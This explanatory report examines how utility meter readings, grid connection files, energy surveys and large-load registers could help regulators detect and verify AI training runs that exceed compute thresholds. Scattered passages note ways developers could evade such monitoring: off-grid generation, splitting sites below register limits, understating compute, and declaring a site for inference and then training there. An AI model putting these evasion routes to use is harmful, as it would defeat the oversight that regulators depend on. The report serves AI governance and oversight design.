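# Tax and utility metering systems as ready-made infrastructure for AI oversight

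## What regulators want to know about training runs, and why power and tax records might help

Tax and utility metering systems are the instruments and records that governments and electricity suppliers use to measure what a business consumes, buys, owns and owes. They include the electricity meter, the monthly bill, the return on which a supplier declares electricity tax, and the business tax return with the audit files behind it. These systems weren't designed with artificial intelligence in mind, but building a large AI model now takes enough electricity and equipment to leave traces in them. An AI regulator, meaning a public body that enforces rules on AI developers, might be able to use such records to learn what developers are doing without having to take their word for it.

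### Training runs and how to measure them

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for combining them with an input to produce an output. In a training run, computers use data to set the parameters. They give the model an example, measure the error in its output, adjust the parameters to reduce that error, and repeat the process for weeks or months. Inference comes after training, when the developer or its customers run the finished model to answer requests. Training and inference use much the same machines, often in the same building, and a data center devoted to inference can draw as much power as one devoted to training.

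The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can calculate the total from the model's size and training data, since the most common designs need about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider who does not know the model's design has to multiply the number of chips by their working speed and the time they ran.

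The relevant chips are accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which are built for the arithmetic that AI needs. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers still use as a reference point, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. Real workloads run below the peak because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of peak speed that a workload achieves is its utilization. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they would pass 10²⁵ total operations after 29 days and 10²⁶ after more than nine months.

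Power, measured in megawatts (MW), is the rate of electricity use at a given moment, and energy, measured in gigawatt-hours (GWh), is the total used over a period. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI treaties, puts the power draw of a facility with 10,000 H100s at about 10 MW. At that level, the facility would use 7.2 GWh in 30 days, and the utility would bill a customer for it. That customer may not be the AI developer, because the owner of a colocation data center rents space and power to several tenants and may hold the utility account itself.

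### The thresholds, and how a regulator learns that someone has crossed one

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a law places duties on a model's developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why lawmakers single out computation: outsiders can detect training because it needs facilities that consume a lot of power, states can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted.

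As of December 2026, two thresholds are in force, one in the European Union and one in California. Two more, in New York and Illinois, take effect on January 1, 2027. The figures below come from a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and the state laws' starting dates come from another law firm, DLA Piper (2026).

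| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must hand over or publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Applies; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 1, 2026 | Public report on each new model |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Starts January 1, 2027 | Public report; registration of large developers |
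| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Starts January 1, 2027; outside audits from 2028 | Public report; disclosure statement filed with a state agency |
| US federal rules | None | Voluntary framework | Whatever companies choose to share |

In the EU, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says the developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Lawmakers amended the Act in May 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to an updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Crowell & Moring still gave 10²⁵ as the EU figure in July. The imaginary model of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be subject to the European duties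 but none of the American ones.

The three states put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York requires these developers to register with the state by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ so far, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

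President Biden's 2023 executive order also tied reporting duties to a compute threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026, lets companies offer their models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The order sets no compute threshold. Congress may still set one. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act used 10²⁶ operations, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office specifies that the count includes the original training run and any substantial modification afterwards. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted a revised FRONTIER Act among three serious federal bills, none of which Congress had enacted.

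Under all of these regimes, regulators learn of a training run mainly because the developer reports it. The EU AI Act's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to report after its model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. Developers know early because they allocate computing resources before training starts, according to Recital 112 of the Act, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The state laws focus more on models and companies than on runs. Under these laws, a developer publishes its report before deploying a new model, so a model it never deploys may go unreported. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

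Ansari compared the EU, the United States and Britain and found that regulators in all three rely on compute figures reported by developers. None has an independent technical means of checking that the figures are right or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That gives developers near the regulatory threshold more reason to underreport compute. The unit that evaluates models for the Commission had 36 staff when those powers took effect, which is a small team for finding undeclared runs (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

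If the Commission "becomes aware" of a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported to it, Article 52 lets it designate the model on its own initiative. The article does not specify how the Commission is to become aware, which leaves room for outside evidence.

### Four questions

An AI regulator needs to know where a computing run is, how large it is, whether it is training a model, and whose it is, either to check a developer's report or to find an unreported run.

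The location of a training run determines which utility and tax office hold relevant records, and it gives inspectors an address. Its size determines whether the law applies, but the laws define size in operations while meters record kilowatt-hours, and converting between them requires assumptions about the chips and their utilization. Even a good estimate of size is of little use if the machines spent the year on inference, climate simulation or cryptocurrency mining, so a regulator also has to know what the work was. Finally, the regulator has to identify the developer, the legal person who bears the duties, who may own neither the building nor the chips.

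A record can be useful for one of these but not another. An electricity meter shows where power is used but not what it is used for. A company's tax return identifies the taxpayer but may combine everything the company owns across many sites.

### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to answer such questions with energy data grew out of work on treaties. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) described ten ways for states to check whether others were keeping an agreement on AI. Energy monitoring was among the five that need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. The investigating state would obtain grid data by espionage, or measure grid activity with its own devices, and then estimate the computation done at a data center from the energy reaching it. They cited a precedent from economics, in which researchers compared China's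 electricity use with its reported growth and inferred from the gap that the growth figures were too high. Wasil and colleagues expected the method to catch only large violations, and noted that a state could evade it by masking a data center's energy use or putting the data center inside a power plant.

By 2026 power monitoring had become a standard entry in such lists, usually with a caveat. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight treaty proposals and found it in five. Ansari's taxonomy of 20 mechanisms rates it as deployable now for coarse detection and in the near term for identifying AI with the help of other signals. Ansari illustrates the distinctive, sustained power draw of a training run with BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages only 150 kilowatts, which somewhat weakens the claim that the draw is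 distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of 100 kilowatts doesn't stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock operations.

At 1 MW, in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, the facilities with similar loads are hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses. At 10 MW a utility can certainly see the load, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, the largest drawing up to 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that power monitoring works best alongside satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of power. They add that monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, and that a developer can defeat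 it by generating electricity off the grid.

These caveats do not all apply to domestic regulation. A treaty inspector may have to find a hidden facility of almost any size, whereas a state enforcing a threshold of 10²⁶ is looking for larger ones. If 10,000 H100s need more than nine months for a run of that size, a developer who wants to finish in three months needs over 30,000 of them and about 30 MW, or somewhat less power with newer, more efficient chips. There are few enough loads of that size for a person to check each one. Getting the utility to cooperate is a legal question within one state rather than a diplomatic obstacle between rivals, though confidentiality rules may still keep the records from an AI regulator.

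A data center that wants hundreds of megawatts has to apply for a grid connection. Some writers on AI and energy would have the applicant declare who owns the site, who its main customers are, and whether it will host training, inference or ordinary cloud work. Auditors would check the answers. The declaration would identify the tenant and the purpose of the load, which a meter does not record, but it would require new rules, so this part of the infrastructure is not ready-made. Politicians have suggested a milder version for reasons that have little to do with AI risk. Senator Warner's office (2026) wants data center operators to be fully transparent about their energy and water needs before they do business in a state or locality, citing rising costs and depleted natural resources.

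Tax records have attracted much less interest. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the eight proposals into categories, none of which concerns tax, although two of the proposals include financial intelligence, the tracking of suspicious payments. This is a little surprising, because federal tax policy supports investment in computing equipment for AI, as Warner's document notes, and a company that claims a tax benefit for its servers has to be able to show the tax authority that it bought them.

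### The case for using the records, and the case against

Power and tax records are attractive mainly because they already exist. Utilities, for example, already read their meters for their own purposes. Counting operations on the chip itself would be the most direct way to learn the size of a run, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

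Those reasons also make the readings fairly trustworthy. A supplier loses money if a large customer's meter reads low, and the customer complains if it reads high. Tax authorities can audit a return and penalize a false one. An AI developer can simply leave a run out of its report to the AI regulator, but it would have to deceive or enlist several parties who keep separate books to remove the same run from the utility's accounts, the landlord's invoices and the tax files. Even a rough figure from those books would let a regulator check whether a developer's report was plausible.

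But utilities keep these records to know how many kilowatt-hours to charge for and whom to charge, and tax offices keep them to work out what a taxpayer owes. Neither has needed to ask what the electricity or the servers were for, so the records don't show which were used for training. The records also arrive late. The 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization pass the EU threshold in 29 days, about one monthly billing cycle, and by the time an annual tax return comes in, the developer may have released the model and begun training the next.

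Ansari also found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes other work for training, and argues that regulators need those error rates before they base decisions on it. A regulator would need very low error rates to fine a company based on its electricity bill, but could accept high ones when using the bill to decide which data center operators to write to first, since a mistake would lead only to a letter and a reply.

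## What electricity meters, bills and connection contracts record

Utilities start keeping records on a large data center well before anyone trains a model there. A hypothetical 100 MW data center in Texas could run about 100,000 H100s. Those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so a regulator enforcing any of the current compute thresholds would want to know about the site. Texas is a useful example because its legislature has specified much of what a customer this large must disclose to connect to the grid.

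### The application

A site's connection file begins with a request for a specific amount of power at a specific location. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, covers sites whose total load would exceed 75 MW, or a lower threshold if the state's Public Utility Commission sets one. The applicant must pay the local utility at least $100,000 for an initial study and show that it controls the land through ownership, a lease or another legal interest. It must also disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, can obtain any information the utility has collected and use it to plan the transmission network.

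An AI regulator with access to these documents would have an address and a legal name early on, though how early depends on what the utility has to build. *Interconnection and Integration of Large Loads* (Shah and Sharma, 2024) reports that Southern Company, which owns utilities in Georgia and neighboring states, needs two to four years to build 115-kilovolt transmission equipment and seven to eight years to build 500-kilovolt equipment.

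The legal name may not show who owns a data center, since data center companies often set up a separate company for each project. Texas officials have faced a similar problem. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the state's interconnection queue. Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their ownership and finances, among other things.

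Many requests also never turn into buildings. ERCOT told the commission that one of its priorities for 2026 was to gather information from the more than 200 gigawatts of large loads in its queue, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Wants Better Information, Clarity from Large Loads* (2026). That equals the load of 2,000 data centers like the imaginary one. The grid operator has cautioned that not all requests result in built projects, Utility Dive reported. In September the commission adopted connection rules that dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and gave projects longer to start drawing power (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). Both changes make it easier to keep a doubtful project in the queue. An AI regulator can therefore use the queue to identify places to watch, but it is a poor guide to how much computing capacity exists.

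### What the customer tells the engineers

Grid engineers need to know how a load will behave as well as how big it is. A data center can disconnect from the grid instantly when the voltage dips, and its cooling motors respond differently from its servers. Southern Company therefore has customers fill in a questionnaire in which they split the total load into computing equipment, cooling and everything else, and give a profile of how the load will vary.

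The most detailed list of questions comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. In May 2026 it sent grid planners and operators an alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Planners should collect, among other things:

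- the minimum and maximum megawatts expected in each season, and a year-by-year forecast if the site will grow
- the fastest rate, in megawatts per minute, at which the load will rise or fall
- the share of power that goes to computing equipment
- details of on-site generation and when the site will switch to it
- what the facility is for, with traditional computing, AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining as examples, and percentages if it has several uses

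The last item comes close to the declaration of purpose that some writers on AI and energy have proposed as a new rule. NERC wants this information because each use may need its own electrical model. The alert also advises planners to review a site again when its owner converts it to a significantly different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, the alert's advice is voluntary. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by August 3, but NERC can't penalize them for ignoring the advice. Second, the answer is a forecast that the customer makes before the site opens. A developer can switch the same accelerators from inference to training in an afternoon, and it isn't obvious that a grid planner would count this as a significantly different application.

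NERC is working on binding rules. *Integration of Large Loads* (Thomas and Zhao, 2026) describes NERC's proposal to register "computational load entities", which would cover sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kilovolts or more and host at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Draft standards would govern the data these entities supply for planning and real-time monitoring.

Grid engineers set size limits according to what could destabilize the network, so the limits can exclude sites whose training runs matter to AI regulators. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, has proposed to define large loads as those above 50 MW and computational loads as large loads with at least 25 MW of computing equipment, according to *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026). In Europe, the association of high-voltage grid operators models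 digital loads individually when they exceed roughly 50 to 100 MW at one connection point, as interface's *From Chips to Grids* explains. A 10 MW site can within a month pass the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations and still fall below all these limits. A 30 MW site that completes a 10²⁶-operation run in three months would have to register under NERC's proposal but would fall outside the Texas and MISO definitions.

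### From the contract to the first full load

The contract between the utility and the customer sets the maximum demand and a ramp schedule, which lists the dates by which the customer expects to draw each additional block of power. Under S.B. No. 6, a customer may post security for each megawatt it requests, and it gets the security back in stages as it meets its ramp milestones and keeps operating. The utility therefore has to compare the schedule with the metered load. That comparison would give an AI regulator a dated record of how quickly the building was filling with working machines.

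NERC also recommends a commissioning test, where possible at full load with the computing equipment installed. The result would give an upper limit on how much computation the site could do that day, although the owner may add equipment later.

In Texas a large customer must tell the utility about backup generators that can't export to the grid and can together serve at least half of the site's demand, and the utility passes the details to ERCOT. In an emergency ERCOT can have the customer either run the generators or cut its load. If it runs the generators, demand at the utility's meter falls while the accelerators run as before. Anyone who reads the meter data without the generator records could mistake the drop for a pause in computing.

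### The meter and the bill

An interval meter records the energy used in each fixed period, commonly 15 to 60 minutes. With 15-minute periods, a steady 100 MW load produces 96 readings a day of 25 MWh each. Over 30 days, that makes 2,880 readings totaling 72 GWh.

The monthly bill condenses the interval readings into total energy and peak demand, which is usually the highest average over any 15 or 30 minutes in the month. It also gives the account holder and service address. The ratio of average to peak demand gives some indication of how steadily a site ran. If the imaginary site used 72 GWh in a 30-day month and peaked at 100 MW, it ran at full power all month. If it used 36 GWh with the same peak, it may have run at half power apart from one 15-minute peak, or at full power for 15 days and not at all for the rest. Only the interval readings can distinguish between these cases.

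Prices can also affect meter readings. Texas has allocated transmission costs according to demand at four moments of peak use on the grid, so a customer that predicts those moments and cuts its load saves money. (S.B. No. 6 required the commission to review this method and amend its rules by the end of 2026.) A dip in the readings on a hot August afternoon may therefore reflect an attempt to reduce these costs rather than a change in AI training.

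The records differ in how fine they are and how quickly they arrive. The delays below are typical ones, and practice varies between utilities.

| Record | Time step | Typical delay | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live measurements at the substation | Seconds | None | Transmission utility, grid operator |
| Interval readings | 15 to 60 minutes | About a day | Utility, grid operator or national data hub |
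| Monthly bill | One month | Days to weeks after the month ends | Utility or retail supplier, customer |
| Fault recorder | Fractions of a second | Retrieved after a disturbance | Transmission utility |

Interval readings seem the most useful of these records for AI oversight. They are detailed enough to show when a site's power use rises, falls or changes pattern, and they arrive soon enough for a regulator to act during a training run that lasts months. Distinguishing training from other work by its power pattern requires the faster measurements, which utilities take to protect the grid and don't routinely archive for anyone else.

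### Who holds the readings

In the United States, who holds a customer's meter readings depends on where the customer is. Roughly 3,000 electric utilities each keep their own customer records. In Texas, the company that owns the wires reads the meter and passes the data to ERCOT, which needs them to settle the wholesale market. Elsewhere, one company may own the power plants, wires and meters, and no outside body necessarily receives each customer's readings.

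Norway and Denmark each have a national data hub through which grid companies pass meter readings to electricity suppliers. Elhub, a subsidiary of the Norwegian grid operator Statnett, runs Norway's, and the Danish grid operator Energinet runs Denmark's. The hubs exist to let customers change supplier and to settle the market's accounts, but they also put each country's readings in one place. An AI regulator with lawful access could ask one organization for every metering point that averaged more than 10 MW in the previous month. A US regulator would have to ask thousands of utilities, or at least the few dozen with large data centers in their territory.

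Without access to such records, outsiders have to estimate. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) describes a Harvard-led study that located 403 very large US data centers and estimated from their power capacity that they use about 82,000 GWh a year. The estimated use of the 142 in Virginia equaled about 15 percent of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the largest seller there, estimated that data centers bought 28 percent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold. The two shares have different denominators, and the researchers counted only very large facilities that they could verify, so the gap doesn't measure their error. But the researchers had to start from building footprints, without the customer accounts that Dominion could use. Federal surveys of utility sales don't help much, since they sort customers into groups as broad as "commercial"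 and "industrial".

### The tenant, the chips and the purpose

Suppose a colocation company owns the 100 MW site and has five tenants, one of which is using 60 MW to train a model. The utility has one customer, the landlord, and one series of readings, which combines the five tenants' use with the cooling and lights. If another tenant shuts down equipment as the training run starts, the total may hardly change. The landlord usually measures each tenant's use with its own meters in order to bill for it, but those readings go into its invoices, not the utility's files.

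The 60 MW tenant could itself be a cloud company that rents its accelerators to an AI developer, in which case even the landlord's invoices would name the cloud company and not the developer. NERC's proposed register would not solve this. According to Thomas and Zhao, it defines a computational load entity as the end user or the entity that hosts end users, so a landlord could register without its tenants appearing. To trace a meter to the developer, a regulator would have to write to the account holder, then to the tenant, then perhaps to the tenant's customer. Each letter would require a legal power and add weeks to the process.

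NERC's list also omits the make and number of accelerators, though it covers the share of power that goes to computing equipment and the settings of backup power supplies. According to interface, traditional data centers hold racks of 5 to 15 kilowatts each, whereas AI clusters now commonly use racks of 30 to 120 kilowatts. The meter at the site boundary doesn't record this difference. Its reading is the same whether six megawatts supply 60 racks at 100 kilowatts or 600 racks at 10 kilowatts.

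As for purpose, the best evidence in the file is what the customer wrote on the form, if anyone asked.

### Why 10 MW does not mean AI

Koopmanschap and Barten considered whether a utility could find AI sites simply by searching its readings. The utility would look for a high load that hardly changes between day and night, which rules out most offices and shops but not the industrial loads already mentioned. Large hospital and university campuses also reach 10 MW.

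Koopmanschap and Barten use an earlier estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, with 70 percent confidence. That is probably an undercount, since it misses some corporate and Chinese facilities. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW, and the number above 1 MW lies between the two ranges. The 403 American facilities in the Harvard-led study average about 23 MW each, so a 10 MW load is not unusual for an American data center. The 137 American cryptocurrency mines have a combined estimated capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average.

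Besides the load, a utility can also check the site plan in the connection file. Koopmanschap and Barten note, in a passage on satellite images, that a 10 MW AI facility fits into about 2,000 square meters and needs a bank of cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A hospital that draws 10 MW is many times bigger than 2,000 square meters. Dividing the metered load by the floor area should therefore remove hospitals, hotels and campuses from the list with little effort. Cryptocurrency mines and other dense data centers would stay on it, along with some factories. Nobody appears to have tried this on a utility's files, so the number of false matches is unknown.

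A regulator could write to the few hundred sites that might remain in a large country. With a 1 MW threshold, the list would be far longer and checking it would require a different approach.

### What the hunt for hidden cryptocurrency mines suggests

Utilities have experience finding computers that their owners want to hide. Cryptocurrency miners run specialized machines day and night, electricity is their main running cost, and some steal it by bypassing the meter. Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, has pursued such miners for years.

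The basic way to detect stolen electricity is to put a meter on the transformer that supplies a street and compare its reading with the sum of the customers' meters. Say the transformer delivers 1,000 kilowatt-hours in an hour, the customers' meters add up to 850, and the wires normally lose 30. The missing 120 kilowatt-hours would run about 40 cryptocurrency mining machines of 3 kilowatts each. Inspectors can then test the supply to each building until they find the one bypassing its meter. If the miner pays for the power, the readings will match apart from the normal losses, but the utility may still notice that a shop or a house is using as much electricity at four in the morning as at noon.

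Both clues depend on an anomaly, either power that nobody has paid for or a load that doesn't suit the building. An AI data center normally shows neither, because it pays its bill and draws the load the utility expected when it approved the connection. Theft also loses the utility money, which gives it a reason to send inspectors, whereas a training run brings in revenue. Where governments tax mining at a special rate, someone has a reason to check what paid-for electricity is used for, but few other rules depend on how it is used.

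A large AI data center is harder to hide from a utility than a small cryptocurrency mining operation. A miner can spread a few dozen machines over several shops and move them when inspectors come near. Nobody can do that with 10,000 accelerators that have to exchange data constantly, or draw 100 MW from the grid without the utility's engineers having planned for it. However, if the owner declared the site as an inference facility and then let a tenant train a model there, every kilowatt-hour would still be accounted for, so a search for missing electricity would not reveal the training.

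## Government energy surveys and registers of large grid users

An AI regulator monitoring American data centers through utility records would have to deal with dozens of companies. Government surveys could reduce that work by gathering the data in one place, but the United States has only begun to collect it. The usual figure for US data centers' electricity use, about 176,000 GWh in 2023 or 4.4 percent of the national total, is a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026).

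A single training run would be too small to notice in a national total. A run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s at 40 percent utilization uses about 70 GWh, or 0.04 percent of that total. A regulator would need the returns for individual sites, so the usefulness of a survey depends on who has to file, above what size, and how soon.

### The new federal survey of data centers

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistical agency within the US Department of Energy. *Information Is Power*, a 2026 paper by Maksimov for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, traces the agency's origins to the 1973 oil embargo. The government then relied on figures that energy companies volunteered, and much of the public didn't believe those figures.

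EIA's data center surveys also began as voluntary. In March, EIA (2026) announced pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centers there and asked each to report on at least one, so a company could answer in full and still leave out the site where it trains models. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, site characteristics, servers and cooling. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) called the pilots a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey and said it planned a second round, in at least three more states, by the end of September.

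EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover every data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents. Each would report annually on the previous year, and the form would take nearly nine hours to complete. EIA would publish only aggregate statistics. Comments close on January 26, 2027, and EIA intends to run the first survey that year.

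It isn't yet clear whether companies will have to answer the survey. EIA promised in an April letter that it would be mandatory, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's office welcomed that plan in *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), but the Federal Register notice doesn't address the point, according to Voltgrid News. The notice places the new form within EIA's statistics on energy use in commercial buildings, and EIA has traditionally let building owners decline that survey. Utilities, by contrast, must complete EIA's main electricity forms. A voluntary survey would still improve the national statistics, but a developer that wanted to hide a training run could ignore it.

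The survey's 1 MW size limit is low enough for AI oversight. A site with 1,000 H100s draws about 1 MW and needs more than nine months to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer could hardly complete a run above that threshold at a single site too small to file, unless it used much more efficient chips or trained for even longer. The survey would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. This would make it harder for an owner to stay below 1 MW by spreading machines over several buildings.

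EIA has not yet listed the questions for the final form. The pilots asked for power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If the final form keeps that question, a regulator could separate the energy used for computing from the energy used for cooling and other overhead. For example, a site that used 100 GWh with a ratio of 1.25 used 80 GWh for computing.

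### A data center category in the utility survey

Congress has meanwhile ordered a change to an older form through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which mostly concerns environmental reviews and permits for infrastructure. The Senate passed the act 62–33 on November 19 and the House passed it 249–176 on December 1, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). President Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

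The Act reportedly requires EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, one of ten surveys it sends to companies that produce, transmit, deliver or sell electricity (EIA, 2025). Utilities use the form to report their annual sales, revenue and customer numbers for each broad customer group, such as residential and commercial. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, that describes the new duty as separate reporting of electricity sold to data centers. Heinrich's stated aim was to make data centers pay their fair share of electricity and grid costs.

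How much an AI regulator would learn depends on whether utilities report each site or only a total. Dominion's total for Virginia would combine many data centers. But a rural cooperative with a single 100 MW data center running at full load would report 876 GWh for the year, and anyone who knew the area could work out whose electricity it was. EIA publishes Form EIA-861 figures for each utility, so that number might become public unless EIA chose to withhold it.

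Comparing the two forms could also reveal missing or understated returns. A utility has no obvious reason to hide its sales to a data center. If it reported sales of 2,000 GWh to data centers and the operators in its territory declared purchases of only 1,700 GWh on Form EIA-872, an operator had probably failed to file or had understated a site's use. Data centers below 1 MW and differing definitions of a data center would account for some of the gap, but 300 GWh is enough for four runs of 10²⁶ operations on H100s, which would justify inquiries. EIA would have to make the comparison itself, unless a law let an AI regulator see individual returns, because US law restricts the use of statistical survey data for enforcement.

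### Registers of large loads

Maksimov recounts that voltage fluctuations in Virginia once caused 60 data centers to disconnect and switch to their own generators, and grid operators had to cut output from power plants urgently to prevent wider outages. A list of large loads helps engineers prepare for such events.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, has reportedly approved a proposal requiring utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a large-load register. 商傳媒, drawing on an article on the legal news site JD Supra, ties the requirement to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. The requirement may therefore not apply nationwide. PJM's territory includes Northern Virginia, which has one of the largest concentrations of data centers in the world.

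According to the same account, NERC has also sent FERC reliability standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's proposed register of computational load entities has a lower threshold, 20 MW. If both thresholds are kept, a 30 MW data center would have to register but would not have to meet the standards, including any requirement to supply operating data.

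The Texas connection files for sites above 75 MW are also a register, but of planned capacity rather than connected loads. A 45 MW site with H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 64 days without appearing in those files or on a 50 MW register. An owner could also avoid being listed by ordering slightly less power or splitting the machines between two sites. Still, one advantage of a register over an annual survey is that, if utilities add each customer on connection, a regulator could learn of a new site before a developer finishes its first training run there.

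### Reporting in the European Union

Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, the European Union already requires owners and operators to report on any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, except those that serve only defense or civil protection. The first reports were due by September 15, 2024. Later reports are due by May 15 each year and cover the previous calendar year.

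Each return gives the operator's name, the site's location and its installed computing power. It also gives the site's total energy use, the amount used by computing equipment, and figures on water, waste heat and renewable energy. The operator states whether the site serves one company or rents space to others, but not whether it trains AI models. Operators also report server capacity, but this measure relies on a benchmark for ordinary servers and can't be converted into training operations. The Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU, and keeps individual returns confidential.

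On paper, this is close to what Form EIA-872 would provide, with a lower size threshold and a clear duty to answer, but many operators failed to report in the first round. A legal duty doesn't produce a complete list of sites unless someone looks for the missing ones, and national energy authorities have had little reason to look for AI training in particular.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption, the computing resources used for training, and the training time. Developers of some open-source models are exempt. The Commission's AI Office can request this documentation. If a developer reported that a training run used 7 GWh at a site whose operator had declared only 3 GWh of computing energy for the year, one of them would need to explain the discrepancy.

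That check works only if the energy figure comes from a meter. When a developer doesn't know how much energy its training used, the Act lets it estimate the figure from the computing resources. A developer that understated its operations would then understate its energy use by the same proportion, and the two figures would still agree. A developer that rents its accelerators may never see a meter reading.

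### When cryptocurrency miners refused to answer

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has tried once before to collect data quickly from a computing industry. In January 2024 it obtained emergency clearance to survey 82 commercial cryptocurrency mining companies without the usual period for public comment. The companies were to report monthly from February to July on their sites, electricity use and machines, and those that refused faced penalties. EIA justified the hurry by citing the rising price of Bitcoin, which encouraged more mining, and the strain that cold weather had put on the grid.

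Riot Platforms, a large mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued in a Texas federal court on February 22. They argued that no emergency existed and that the survey would force companies to reveal sensitive business information. The judge temporarily blocked the survey the next day. About a week later EIA settled, agreeing to abandon the emergency survey, destroy the answers it had already received, and invite public comment before trying again.

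The judge objected mainly to the shortcut, and the case ended before any court could decide whether EIA may compel answers from computing companies in general. Form EIA-872 avoids that objection because EIA is allowing 60 days for comments. But the ordinary route is slow. Eight months passed between the launch of the data center pilots and the proposal of the form, which still needs clearance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. An AI regulator that wanted EIA to add a question should expect to wait at least a year for the first answers, and longer if a company sued, especially since the largest AI developers can afford better lawyers than most Bitcoin miners.

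### Annual forms and three-month runs

Suppose a developer begins a run of 10²⁶ operations in early January 2027 and finishes in early April, using a little over 30 MW. The table shows when the annual schemes would produce a return covering the run.

| Scheme | Who files | Smallest site | What the public sees | Return covering the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Data center operators | 1 MW | National statistics | 2028 |
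| Form EIA-861 with a data center category | Utilities | Not yet settled | Figures for each utility | 2028, if the change takes effect in time |
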